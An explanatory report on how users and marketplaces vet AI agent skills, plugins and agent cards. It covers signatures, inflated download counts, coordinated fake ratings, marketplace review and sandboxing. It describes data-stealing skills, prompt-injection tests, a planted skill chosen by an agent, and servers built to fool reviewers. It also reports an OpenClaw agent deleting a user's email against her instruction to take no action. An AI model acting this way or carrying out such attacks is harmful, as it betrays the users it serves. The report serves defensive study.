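Most users don't have time to review every version of every skill, alone and in combination, so many judge a skill by its publisher's name, a "verified" badge, or how many people have installed it. These signs support four separate claims that are easily confused: a particular person or company published the skill, the files arrived unaltered, other users were satisfied, and the skill is safe. A skill that steals passwords can come from a known publisher, arrive intact and have thousands of satisfied users.

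### What a signature proves

To sign a skill, the publisher's software calculates a hash of the files and combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. NVIDIA signs its own skills this way. The signature covers the whole folder, so a strict check fails if someone changes a line or adds a file. NVIDIA says many registries can identify who uploaded a skill, but far fewer let users check the files after downloading them.

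According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." Suppose the malicious CSV skill's author signs it. The signature is valid because the files, including the instruction to upload the table, are exactly those the author released. In the terms of *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, a signature ties a skill to the signer's name but doesn't tie its behaviour to its claims.

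Signatures help against tampering. The altered PowerPoint skill, with its three added lines, couldn't have carried a valid signature from the original publisher. But the attacker could have signed the copy with another key, so the check works only for a user who knows whose key to expect. An ordinary hash can't show that the two versions are related. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes a fingerprint that allows a skill's parts to be compared separately. This could identify a tampered copy and locate the change, though someone would still have to judge whether the change was harmful.

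Attackers can also get a genuine signature by taking over the process that produces it. On May 11, 2026, they released 84 malicious files across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript tools. Each file carried a valid provenance attestation, which is a signed record of the repository a package came from and the service that built it. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for such records, traces the attack in three steps:

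1. The attackers proposed a code change, and an automated check ran their code with the project's own privileges.
2. The code planted altered files in a storage area that the project's release process also used.
3. When the release process loaded those files, the attackers' code copied its temporary login from memory and used it to publish.

The attestations accurately named the repository and the release process. A user who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

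SLSA argues that a build service with stricter isolation would have stopped this attack. This is convincing because the attack needed both the shared storage and the exposed login. But users would then have to trust the operator of the build service instead of each developer. An independent group could also rebuild a package from its source and compare the results, which would reveal interference during the build but not malicious code in the source. For skills, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) suggests a public log of every release. Publishers could watch such a log for releases they hadn't made.

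### What a badge means

A "verified" badge covers only what its issuer has checked, and issuers check different things. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub relies on GitHub logins, so a publisher's name there shows little more than control of a GitHub account. NVIDIA applies "verified" to skills that it has catalogued, scanned, evaluated, signed and documented. NVIDIA says the scan looks for risky behaviour, the evaluation measures whether the skill improves an agent's work, and the signature lets users confirm that they received the files it reviewed. Protection against password theft depends mainly on the scan, and scanners miss some attacks.

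A badge can also be accurate on a skill that many users should avoid. Tencent publishes the scanning skill that sends the user's model keys to a scanning server. A badge confirming Tencent as the publisher wouldn't help a user decide whether to trust that server.

More detailed labels could reduce the confusion. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes four levels, from "unverified" to "formal". At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed capabilities. At the "tested" level, it has also passed adversarial tests. The agent's software would reject any skill labelled above the level its signer was authorised to grant. Users would know how much checking a label represents, but they would still depend on the signer's judgement.

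### Stars and download counts

GitHub stars apply to a whole repository, which may contain many skills, so a skill that nobody has tried shows the same star count as the one that made the repository popular. Holzbauer and colleagues found 7,725 skills on skills.sh in 528 repositories that each had more than 1,000 stars, about 15 per repository. The Hacker News reported that AIR's test skill acquired about 36,000 stars when the owners of a popular collection accepted it.

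Scanners flagged 21.4% of the skills in these popular repositories and 16.2% of skills with more than 1,000 installations, against 19.3% of all the skills.sh skills in the comparison. Popularity therefore made little difference to how often scanners flagged a skill. Because most flags are false alarms, this doesn't show that popular skills are malicious as often as others.

Very high popularity may be some evidence that a skill is safe. Snyk found almost no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, according to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*. However, Snyk didn't scan the whole site for comparison, and up to 9% of the popular skills had weaknesses such as careless handling of passwords. Snyk also drew its sample in February, before the malicious Paperclip copies reached the site's trending list in July.

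Download counts can be inflated. The security researcher O'Reilly told The Stack that he had raised the count of a test skill on ClawHub to over 4,000 by sending the same request in a loop. ClawHub later limited requests and ignored repeated downloads within an hour. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, reports that these checks could be bypassed because a function for increasing the counter was open to anyone, with no login or limit.

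Silverfort published a skill on ClawHub for managing Outlook email and calendars, then made more than 20,000 false download requests. The skill rose to first in its category. Over the next six days, it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, each time sending Silverfort the user's name and the computer's network name. One person can run a skill repeatedly, so the number of users may be far lower. ClawHub fixed the flaw that allowed the false downloads within 24 hours of Silverfort's report on March 16, 2026.

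Download counts can mislead agents as well as people. When Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked the planted one because it had the highest search score, which was partly based on downloads. Choosing skills by usefulness alone doesn't solve the problem either. *Skill-Composer* (2026) presents a system that combines skills from several marketplaces, and acknowledges that the system ignores where the skills came from and who checked them.

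Even genuine downloads don't show that users were satisfied, because the count includes people who unknowingly installed malware. In early 2026, OpenSourceMalware found that one publisher's malicious skills had almost 7,000 downloads and included some of the most downloaded on ClawHub. Li, Wu and colleagues recommend that marketplaces give verified results of installations more weight than raw downloads, and look for coordinated attempts to inflate the numbers.

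### Agents that describe themselves

Users can read a skill's files, but they can inspect much less of an agent that runs on someone else's servers. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format that lets agents from different makers give one another work, each agent publishes an agent card. Google Cloud's reference for the card lists fields for the agent's name, description, address and skills, all of which the publisher fills in. A2A's specification lets agents cooperate based on these declared capabilities without revealing their plans or how their tools work. This protects trade secrets, but it means a caller can't check the card against the agent's inner workings.

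A publisher can sign the card to guard against tampering. A client fetches the card before it has any reason to trust the agent, so someone who altered an unsigned card could send the client's requests to another address or remove a login requirement. Both signing and checking are optional, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents.

A signed card can still come from an impostor. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the signature comes with the address of a key set, from which the client fetches the key to check it. An impostor could supply the address of their own key set, so the client must know which addresses belong to the real publisher. Even then, the signature only confirms who made the claims about what the agent can do, not whether they are accurate.

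### The market for lemons

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that accepting such cards at face value will drive out reliable agents. The title refers to economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average further.

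Mittal's formal model has five premises:

1. Callers give more work or money to agents they believe to be more reliable.
2. Some agents are more reliable than others, and each provider knows which kind it has.
3. With ordinary agent cards, any provider can make any claim at no cost, and nobody checks it.
4. If a suitable test exists, passing it costs more for an unreliable agent than for a reliable one.
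5. Providers seek the greatest gain, and callers draw sensible conclusions from what they see.

If one description on an agent's card made callers trust the agent more than other descriptions did, every provider would use it, since changing a description is free. Callers could not then use the description to tell agents apart, and they would treat every agent as average. If half the agents were right 92% of the time and half 55% of the time, callers would expect 73.5% from all of them. A provider who paid to make an agent more reliable would earn nothing extra, so no provider would pay, and reliability would fall to the lower level.

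Mittal's main remedy is screening, which means testing agents before trusting them. A caller can give an agent a task whose answer the caller already knows. An independent tester can also run a public benchmark and sign the full record, so others can repeat the test. Results would expire after a fixed time, and a provider who changed the underlying model would need new ones.

A screening test separates reliable agents from unreliable ones only if passing is worth the cost for providers of reliable agents but not for providers of unreliable ones. Suppose callers pay $10 to an agent they consider reliable and $6 to one they don't. If passing costs a reliable agent's provider $1, the provider keeps $9 by taking the test. If passing costs an unreliable agent's provider $6, the provider would keep only $4, less than the $6 it would get without the test. If passing cost that provider only $3, it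 would keep $7 and take the test too, so callers could not use the result to tell the agents apart.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but they describe an extreme case, since callers often see whether the work was good and can stop using a bad agent. Mittal reports no measurements from a live market, only a simulation with chosen values. The model also assumes that providers know how reliable their agents are, although Mittal emphasises elsewhere in the article that agents can sincerely overrate themselves. The cost of cheating won't deter a provider who doesn't realise that the claim is false, though failing a test might correct the mistake.

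The model also assesses competence but not honesty, so this kind of screening covers only part of the risk for a company with confidential documents. A malicious agent that summarises contracts well would pass every test task and could then send copies of the contracts to its publisher.

### Ratings in a public registry

Ratings from earlier clients might warn new ones about incompetent or dishonest agents. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorised operators.

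*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13. Most were placeholders. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

A new blockchain account needs money for transaction fees, and the ledger shows who sent the first payment. To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers grouped those whose accounts traced back to the same funder, then removed all feedback from these groups.

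| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

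On Base, 24,822 agents lost all their feedback. Accounts in the largest groups with a shared funder worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. A shared funder alone isn't proof of manipulation, because one service might pay the fees for many unrelated customers.

Other evidence against the ratings doesn't depend on the grouping. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no record of a payment or task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made even one payment of the type clients there use to pay agents. Some reviewers may have used free services, but nobody can confirm that from the registry.

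Faking a good score is also cheap. Suppose an agent has four ratings that average 85 out of 100. Two more ratings of 100 raise the average to 90. In general, raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t* takes this many perfect scores, rounded up:

k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect rating to reach a score of 90. The registry also doesn't limit ratings to 100, so a single rating of 360 would lift an agent with nine ratings averaging 60 to a score of 90. An attacker can use the same method to ruin a competitor's score.

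ERC-8004 warns against unfiltered averages of reviews and leaves it to other services to select credible reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for rating reviewers didn't exist yet. The registry has continued to grow, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains by October. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ledger can keep these records intact but can't show whether an agent used a tool safely.

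### Deposits, credentials and limits on fake identities

Requiring a deposit is one way to discourage false claims. Mittal suggests that agents and testers could put up money and lose it if a later check contradicts them. Xiong and colleagues recommend something similar for reviewers, with the cost rising with the rating's influence. On Base, even a $1 deposit would be about 370 times the present cost of a rating. But someone has to settle disputes, and a deposit large enough to deter a thief could exclude hobbyists while having little effect on large companies.

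Another proposal, *InterSAGE* (2026), requires every skill that an agent advertises to have a credential signed by the skill's distributor and tied to the agent's identity. The paper claims too much when it says that agents then couldn't advertise capabilities they lack, because the credential shows that an agent holds a particular skill, not that the skill works. It also overstates when it says that the checks would prevent attacks like ClawHavoc, since those attackers could have signed their own skills. The system would stop them only if someone decided which distributors to accept.

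A credential can also include test results. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) proposes one that links to full records of test runs with the skill and of comparison runs. Anyone can recalculate the scores from these records, which reduces the need to trust the tester. But the scores measure whether the skill is useful, and a useful skill can still be malicious.

To make fake reviewers less effective, Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, requiring proof of a payment or task, and limiting the combined influence of accounts that share a funder. Proof of payment would only partly help, because an attacker could pay their own agent from a second account and get most of the money back.

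Zhang and colleagues instead limit what fake identities can gain. In AgentValve, each participant sets a limit on how much it will trust another, and payments can go only through a chain of participants with enough unused trust. Suppose honest participants extend a total of $20 of trust to an attacker's accounts. The attacker can create thousands more accounts that vouch for one another, but honest clients still can't have more than $20 at risk. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. This protects only payments, so it wouldn't limit the damage from a leaked password.

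Critics can object that these remedies favour established companies or bring back the central authorities that open networks were meant to avoid. This objection applies to AgentValve, which starts from a set of participants that everyone must assume to be honest. A new provider pays a fee to get its first connection from one of them. Mittal concedes that reputation systems can entrench early arrivals and that independent testing is hard to organise without creating a new central authority. He proposes that testers publish reproducible results, so that callers who trust no tester can run the tests themselves. This is a good solution for public benchmarks, but not for secret tests or for work whose quality is hard to check.

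A company that needs ten skills can limit itself to a few known publishers and lose little, but an open marketplace that did the same would shut out most of its authors. An unknown author's skill is easier to vet than their remote agent, because others can read and run the skill's files and judge them on their contents rather than on the author's reputation.

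## Marketplace review: who checks and who answers

A marketplace operator can check an unknown author's skill once on behalf of everyone who might install it. The operator can also take the skill down, which a scanner cannot do. Review here means that someone decides, under stated rules, whether to list, label, block or remove an extension. A scan is one input to that decision. If two scanners report that the malicious CSV skill uploads the user's table, the operator still has to choose whether to hide it, label it or leave it alone.

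### How ClawHub's checks changed

ClawHub began with very little review. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. After researchers found hundreds of malicious skills, OpenClaw let signed-in users report skills, according to The Hacker News. ClawHub automatically hid any skill reported by more than three users, and moderators could then restore or delete it. Automatic hiding depended on several people noticing a problem, and four hostile accounts could have used it to hide a harmless skill.

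In February 2026, OpenClaw began approving, labeling or blocking skills according to VirusTotal's verdicts. Suspicious skills stayed available "for transparency". OpenClaw also promised to rescan every active skill daily and invited publishers to report false alarms by email.

By May, publishers could also request a new scan with a single command, according to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*. A rescan is a poor appeal when a scanner's verdicts vary between runs. If a scanner flags a borderline skill half the time, three scans give the publisher a 7 in 8 chance of at least one pass, with no change to the skill. A malicious publisher could also keep rescanning until a skill passed, unless ClawHub limited the number of requests.

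ClawHub now labels each release, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains what users should do about each label:

| Label | What it means for a user |
| --- | --- |
| Pass | The audit found no visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings first; the release may be legitimate |
| Warn | Use extra caution because of a serious concern |
| Malicious | Do not install |

A separate risk level indicates how much power the release has when used as intended. For example, a skill that publishes posts from the user's account might get "Review" with medium risk, because it does what it claims but can act in the user's name. This separation is an improvement over SkillSpector's score, which mixes power with suspicion.

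ClawScan, OpenClaw's own auditing system, produces the final verdict. It takes into account the findings of SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, but Tencent's scanner can't block a skill by itself. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent. By that standard, the clawcall skill should pass because it sends its key only to the phone service it uses, while the CSV skill should fail.

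ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings off the public page, so a skill labelled "Pass" may have findings that users can't see. It also refuses any skill that contains compiled Python files, because Tencent's scanner can't inspect them yet. OpenClaw's internal notes describe tests that recreate audits that had timed out, including one of a skill whose only file was under 8 kilobytes. In February, OpenClaw promised daily rescans, but the page on audits doesn't mention them.

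### ClawHub's rules for publishers

OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans scrambled installation commands and undeclared requirements for passwords or private keys. It also bans installers that download a script and run it immediately, unless users have a clear way to review the script. ClawHavoc's instructions for Mac users would break that rule. The policy forbids publishers from inflating their download counts, as Silverfort did in its test, and from filling the site with hundreds of nearly identical skills.

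Much of the enforcement is automatic. Every day, ClawHub checks publishers for signs of abuse and warns those above a threshold. If a publisher is still above it at the first check after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without further review, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. OpenClaw doesn't promise to warn publishers first in obvious cases. Staff handle copyright complaints by hand.

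If ClawHub blocks a skill as malicious, its publisher can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. This is fair to honest publishers, but the results could also help an attacker work out which lines to disguise. Banned publishers can appeal through a form.

The new checks have not kept every malicious skill out. Unit 42 examined ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the site had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The Paperclip copies on skills.sh were also removed after outside researchers found them.

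### Directories that leave more to the user

On skills.sh, users see security audits from three outside companies: Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket. The scanners are closed-source and run on the companies' own servers, so Yang and colleagues could not examine how the scanners reach their verdicts. Users have to decide how much weight to give each audit.

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *clawhub* (2026), an audit dated March 12, gives a "Pass" and a risk level of "SAFE" to a skill that lets an agent search ClawHub and install other skills from it. The rating may be right for the installer, but it can't apply to the other skills the agent installs with it.

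SkillsMP and skills.rest don't scan skills. SkillsMP requires two stars, but one person with two GitHub accounts can supply both. The two marketplaces do remove skills that people report, as they did with the 157 that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported. Another marketplace, SkillMD, runs Cisco's scanner, SkillSpector and its own tool, which reports four kinds of capability but has no severity levels or rule for blocking.

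The maintainer of each Claude Code plugin marketplace decides what to list. A company might list only plugins that its security staff have read, but a marketplace run by a stranger might include anything.

### OpenAI's plugin directory

OpenAI reviews plugins before it lists them in the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. These plugins contain skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both. Developers must first verify their identity, or their connection to the company they want to publish for. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the rest of the process:

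1. The developer uploads a ZIP file, and automated checks examine the plugin's description and scan its skills.
2. If the plugin uses an MCP server, the developer proves control of the server's web domain, and OpenAI scans the tools that the server offers.
3. For a plugin with a server, the developer also supplies five requests it should handle, three it should not carry out, a video, and a demo account if users have to log in.
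4. OpenAI's review team approves or rejects the plugin.
5. If the team approves it, the developer chooses when to publish.

The skill scans must finish successfully before the developer can submit the plugin, but the developer can leave some other automated findings for the review team to consider.

Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, a plugin may act only within the task the user authorised. Its descriptions must not conceal behaviour or include requests for secrets or instructions to prefer the plugin to competitors. The CSV skill's upload would break these rules. Developers must also list each operation as a separate tool, so that they cannot get approval for one general-purpose tool and then use it to run operations the reviewers never saw.

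The review team's tests have a serious weakness because the developer writes the test requests, creates the demo account and controls the MCP server. A dishonest developer could program the server to recognise the demo account and behave well whenever someone uses it.

OpenAI requires developers to upload a new package when they change a skill or the plugin's description, and that package goes through its own checks and review. Changes to the tools on a server don't need a new package. OpenAI scans each server daily and lets changes go live once they pass automated checks. If a scan flags a change to an existing tool, the approved description stays in use. New tools remain unavailable until OpenAI approves them.

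The daily scan examines how the server describes its tools, so it might miss a harmful change in the code behind them.

Developers can appeal a flagged tool change, and automatic updates to the server stop during the appeal. They can contest the rejection of a whole plugin by replying to the email that announces it.

### Policy violations in the GPT Store

The GPT Store, OpenAI's previous marketplace, offers the best evidence of how well large-scale review works. It opened in January 2024 and hosted custom GPTs, a simple kind of community-built agent that users make by equipping ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and tools. OpenAI policed the store with automated systems, human reviewers and user reports.

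*GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched OpenAI's GPT Store every two weeks for 10,000 common English words and collected 755,297 GPTs between March and October 2024. A model compared each GPT's name, description and suggested questions with 11 kinds of forbidden use, such as fraud and malware. Two of the researchers reviewed the 3,166 GPTs it selected and agreed that 2,051 of them, or 0.27% of the collection, broke OpenAI's policies.

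Wang and colleagues happened to judge the same share of skills malicious, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the 2,051 GPTs seem to have offered to help users do something forbidden rather than to harm them. The most popular, with 300,000 interactions, disguised AI-written text and ranked 18th in the store's writing category. Someone vetting an agent would probably worry more about the 446 GPTs that contained malicious web domains, most of which were for phishing or malware. Shen and colleagues found these by scanning the web domains across all the GPTs.

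The count of 2,051 is probably an undercount because the researchers could see what each GPT's builder displayed but not the instructions that controlled it. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier team that reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand and found eight violations, or 0.8%.

On September 11, 2024, Shen and colleagues reported to OpenAI the 1,804 violating GPTs they had found by then. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, in the largest wave of removals the researchers observed. OpenAI could evidently act quickly once it had a list, so finding violations was probably harder than removing them.

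Five builders created similar GPTs after their originals were removed. One of them lost "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" around the end of July and published "Vortex GPT" on August 3. In four hours, another builder published 97 GPTs for evading AI detectors. A public identity didn't indicate good behaviour, since 7.8% of the builders who broke the rules had linked a LinkedIn account, compared with 5.5% of the others.

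*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a framework for evaluating whether custom GPTs comply with policy. But OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans and encourages users to replace them with plugins (*Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*). Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) gives the date as December 11, 2026, although OpenAI warns that details may vary by plan. Google will start retiring Gems, its custom assistants, in March 2027, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*.

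When a plugin replaces a custom GPT, reviewers should vet it from scratch, even if they already vetted the GPT. The plugin can combine the old instructions with connections to other apps, which may give it access that the GPT never had.

### Who is responsible for a harmful skill

Under ClawHub's rules, users should report a malicious skill to ClawHub, which can remove it. If a skill is only vulnerable, they should contact its publisher, because ClawHub "does not maintain or patch" other people's code. A user whose password has leaked may not know whether the publisher was hostile or careless, and therefore whom to contact. If a careless publisher has abandoned the skill, there may be nobody to fix it.

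OpenAI also makes developers responsible for their plugins. Developers must follow their own published privacy policies and give users a working support contact. OpenAI can remove a plugin that breaks the rules, even after approving it. The main practical difference from ClawHub is that OpenAI has verified the developer's identity, while ClawHub may have only a GitHub account.

| | ClawHub | skills.sh | SkillsMP | OpenAI's plugin directory |
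| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is checked | Files, requested access and fit with the description | Skills, by three outside scanners | Two GitHub stars; no scan | Descriptions, skills and tools; people also test plugins with servers |
| Who decides | ClawScan, with staff for some cases | Mostly the user | Mostly the user | OpenAI's review team |
| What happens after an update | ClawHub audits the new release | Author can change the files at any time | Scraper copies changes at its next visit | New package goes to review; server tools get daily scans |
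| Who fixes flawed code | Publisher | Author of the repository | Author of the repository | Developer |

The penalties in OpenClaw's and OpenAI's rules are mainly removal and loss of publishing access. These penalties protect future users but can't undo the theft of a password. A company whose agent leaks customer records will probably have to answer to those customers itself, whatever label the skill had.

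### Open publishing or a curated catalogue

ClawHub lets anyone publish and relies mainly on automated checks, while OpenAI has people approve plugins before publication. Supporters of open publishing can argue that only about 0.3% of skills are malicious, so approval in advance would delay more than 300 harmless skills for each malicious one it stopped. Reading the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub, at half an hour each, would also take about 42,600 hours, or 21 years of full-time work for one person, without counting updates. Open publishing also gives an unknown student the same chance to list a skill as a large company.

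The best objection is that automated checks produce too many warnings for people to take seriously. SkillSpector warns against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's skills, so a user who considers 20 random skills can expect about nine warnings, probably none of them for a malicious skill. After investigating a few false alarms, most people would probably start to ignore the warnings. ClawHub's newer labels could help, but only if it uses "Warn" sparingly.

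In a curated catalogue, reviewers can question a developer before any user is at risk. Verifying developers' identities also makes it harder for them to return under a new name, as the builder of Vortex GPT did. The operator can exclude whole categories of risk too. OpenAI, for example, doesn't accept plugins that transfer money or contain hooks. Human review can still miss many violations, as it did in the GPT Store, although the store had far more listings than a small catalogue would.

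Critics of curation can argue that strict rules shut out niche tools. OpenAI doesn't approve plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to other companies' services. It would probably refuse a hobbyist's tool that connects an agent to a local library's catalogue without the library's involvement, even if the tool was harmless. Volunteers may also struggle to provide a privacy policy, a support contact, a video and a demo account that keeps working for later reviews.

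Some developers have had trouble finding out whether they could apply. In *How can third-party community plugins be published to the Codex marketplace?*, a developer asks on OpenAI's forum whether there is a public process for listing a community plugin. OpenAI now has one, but warns that plugins containing only skills may have to meet additional requirements.

Human review can also delay security fixes. OpenAI reviews only one package per plugin at a time. A developer who discovers a password leak while another version is under review has to wait for the decision or cancel the review and start again.

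People can still use a tool that a marketplace excludes. OpenAI tells developers whose plugins depend on hooks to distribute them for manual installation in Codex. Excluding these plugins makes OpenAI's directory safer, but users may get some of the riskiest plugins from sources with the least review.

A marketplace can combine the two approaches by letting anyone publish and saving human review for the skills that could harm the most people. For instance, a reviewer could check each skill before it enters the trending list and recheck popular skills whenever they change. Checking the six Paperclip copies on the skills.sh trending list, including the rest of their repository, would have protected far more people than checking six random skills.

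### Security guidance for the skills standard

Marketplaces currently set their own rules, and the Agent Skills standard doesn't yet provide common ones. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* that when Anthropic donated the standard in October 2026, no shared security guidance existed, and Anthropic proposed some without giving a timetable.

The maintainers could start their guidance from the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10, a list of common risks such as prompt injection and exposed passwords, which ClawScan already uses. They could, for example, ask authors to declare every outside address a skill contacts, which the format doesn't require now. That would make the CSV skill's upload easier to notice, but a dishonest author could leave the address out.

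Anthropic's proposal is aimed at authors and users, so marketplace operators might have no duty to apply the guidance. It would have more effect if operators made it a condition of listing. The guidance could also affect skills packaged in plugins. In August, Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel introduced Agent Plugins, a standard for packaging skills and MCP servers together. A different committee runs Agent Plugins, but the standard uses the same SKILL.md format, so Cornelißen expects changes to the skills standard to affect plugins too. Until there is guidance, he advises people to read any skill from an outside source before installing it, especially its scripts.

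## Permissions and sandboxes, with one skill vetted step by step

A company can read a skill carefully and still misjudge it, so it makes sense to also limit what the skill can access. If the malicious CSV skill runs in a sandbox where it can open only one table and can't access the internet, it can't upload the table. Companies have long used such limits for ordinary software they don't fully trust.

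### The argument for limits

A skill's access limits the harm it can do directly, so a company that keeps that access small enough doesn't have to decide whether the skill is trustworthy. Suppose a skill could steal $500,000 and 0.3% of such skills are malicious, which makes the expected loss $1,500. A clean scan with skill-vetter's accuracy lowers the chance that the skill is malicious to about 1 in 4,400 and the expected loss to about $114. Restricting the skill to an account that holds $1,000 lowers the expected loss to $3 without any scan. It also lowers the worst-case loss to $1,000, which a scan would leave at $500,000.

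The argument is incomplete because people act on what a skill produces. A skill with no password and no network access can still report the wrong total, and someone may pay that amount.

Many useful skills also need access to sensitive data. For *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) read 1,260 skills from SkillsMP to see what each one needs. Of these, 476 never direct the agent to a specific resource such as a file, a program or a web service, so strict limits would barely affect them. The other 784 use 1.8 kinds of resource on average, which suggests that most needs are narrow. But some skills can't work without sensitive data, such as a payroll skill or a password manager. For these, limits reduce the possible damage but can't replace vetting.

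### Least privilege and declared permissions

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The principle goes back to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 work on computer security. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person who asked. *SkillScope* (2026) applies the principle to each request, so a skill may do only what the user's current task permits and requires. For example, a skill that can post invoices should not post any when the user asks for a summary.

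A declaration is a list of the access a skill needs. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, a proposal from a non-profit group that works on software security, has fields for individual files, network addresses and command-line use. A reviewer can treat anything beyond the declared access as a warning sign, but the list doesn't restrict the skill's access by itself. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) describes a skill that declares no network access while its script contacts an outside address. Agents that don't support the proposed fields will ignore them.

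Pan and colleagues built SkillGuard to enforce declarations. Before the agent uses a tool, a hook compares the action with the skill's declaration and blocks anything undeclared. If the action is a command, a second model reads the command and any scripts it uses to work out what access they need. In one test, an attacker had added a backup step to a skill for editing Word documents. The second model found that the backup script would send data to the web, which the skill had not declared, so SkillGuard blocked it.

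The researchers took 50 skills from *SKILL-INJECT* and tested a contextual and an obvious attack on each in three agents.

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded, without and with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks that succeeded, without and with | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini Flash 2.5 | 78% / 54% | 56% / 36% | 92.9% / 92.9% |
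| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% / 6% | 48% / 14% | 97.6% / 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% / 2% | 6% / 4% | 70.7% / 70.7% |

Across the three agents, SkillGuard roughly halved successful attacks, from 108 to 58. Codex gained the most protection but was also the only agent to complete fewer ordinary tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that SkillGuard blocked legitimate steps that the declarations had left out.

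The test favours SkillGuard because the researchers wrote each declaration from the clean version of the skill. A malicious publisher would write their own declaration and could include the upload in it. SkillGuard also acts only before a command starts, so if the second model misjudges a script, SkillGuard does not restrain the script once it is running.

### Separate credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. The service enforces the credential's limits, so they hold even if a skill takes over the machine it runs on. A credential with narrow permissions is therefore one of the strongest controls available.

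OWASP reports that Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to review her inbox without taking any action. The agent deleted large volumes of email before anyone stopped it. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletions even if the agent ignored her instruction.

*Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, warns against giving an agent a person's login, because no one can then tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials that allow only particular actions. Many services still issue keys that never expire and give full access. OWASP goes further and recommends separate credentials for each skill, but this helps only if skills can't read each other's keys.

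A narrow credential can't stop misuse of the actions it permits. For example, a skill allowed to create invoices can create false ones.

### Sandboxes and network limits

The operating system enforces a sandbox, usually by running the skill in a container that holds only the files someone put there. OWASP's example runs a skill's script in a container with the network switched off. OpenClaw offers containers too, but by default its tools run directly on the user's machine, and OWASP believes most users never change that setting.

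Sandboxing only a skill's scripts doesn't stop attacks written as plain-language instructions. The email skill that copied messages to an attacker needed no script, because the agent used its own email tool. The agent's tools therefore have to run under the same limits as the scripts. Even then, a sandbox can't protect anything the company puts inside it, and an attacker may find a flaw that lets a program escape.

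In February 2026, VirusTotal advised companies to block all outgoing network connections except those to a list of named addresses. A firewall or a proxy (a server that all traffic must pass through) enforces the list. This takes some work, since ESET found that 33% of the more than 60,000 skills it had scanned used the internet without any checks or limits.

Stolen data can still leave through an allowed address. Suppose the company lets the agent connect to its online accounting service, where the attacker also has an account. A skill could send the company's invoices to the attacker's account at the same address. Unless the model runs on the company's own machines, the company also has to allow connections to the model's provider.

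### Approval prompts

When an agent needs approval for an action, the software around the model holds the action until a person accepts or rejects it. This safeguard depends on how carefully the person reviews each request. NIST compares the problem to a known attack on logins, in which criminals send repeated notifications until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too often gets people into the same habit of approving requests just to clear them, even when there is no attacker.

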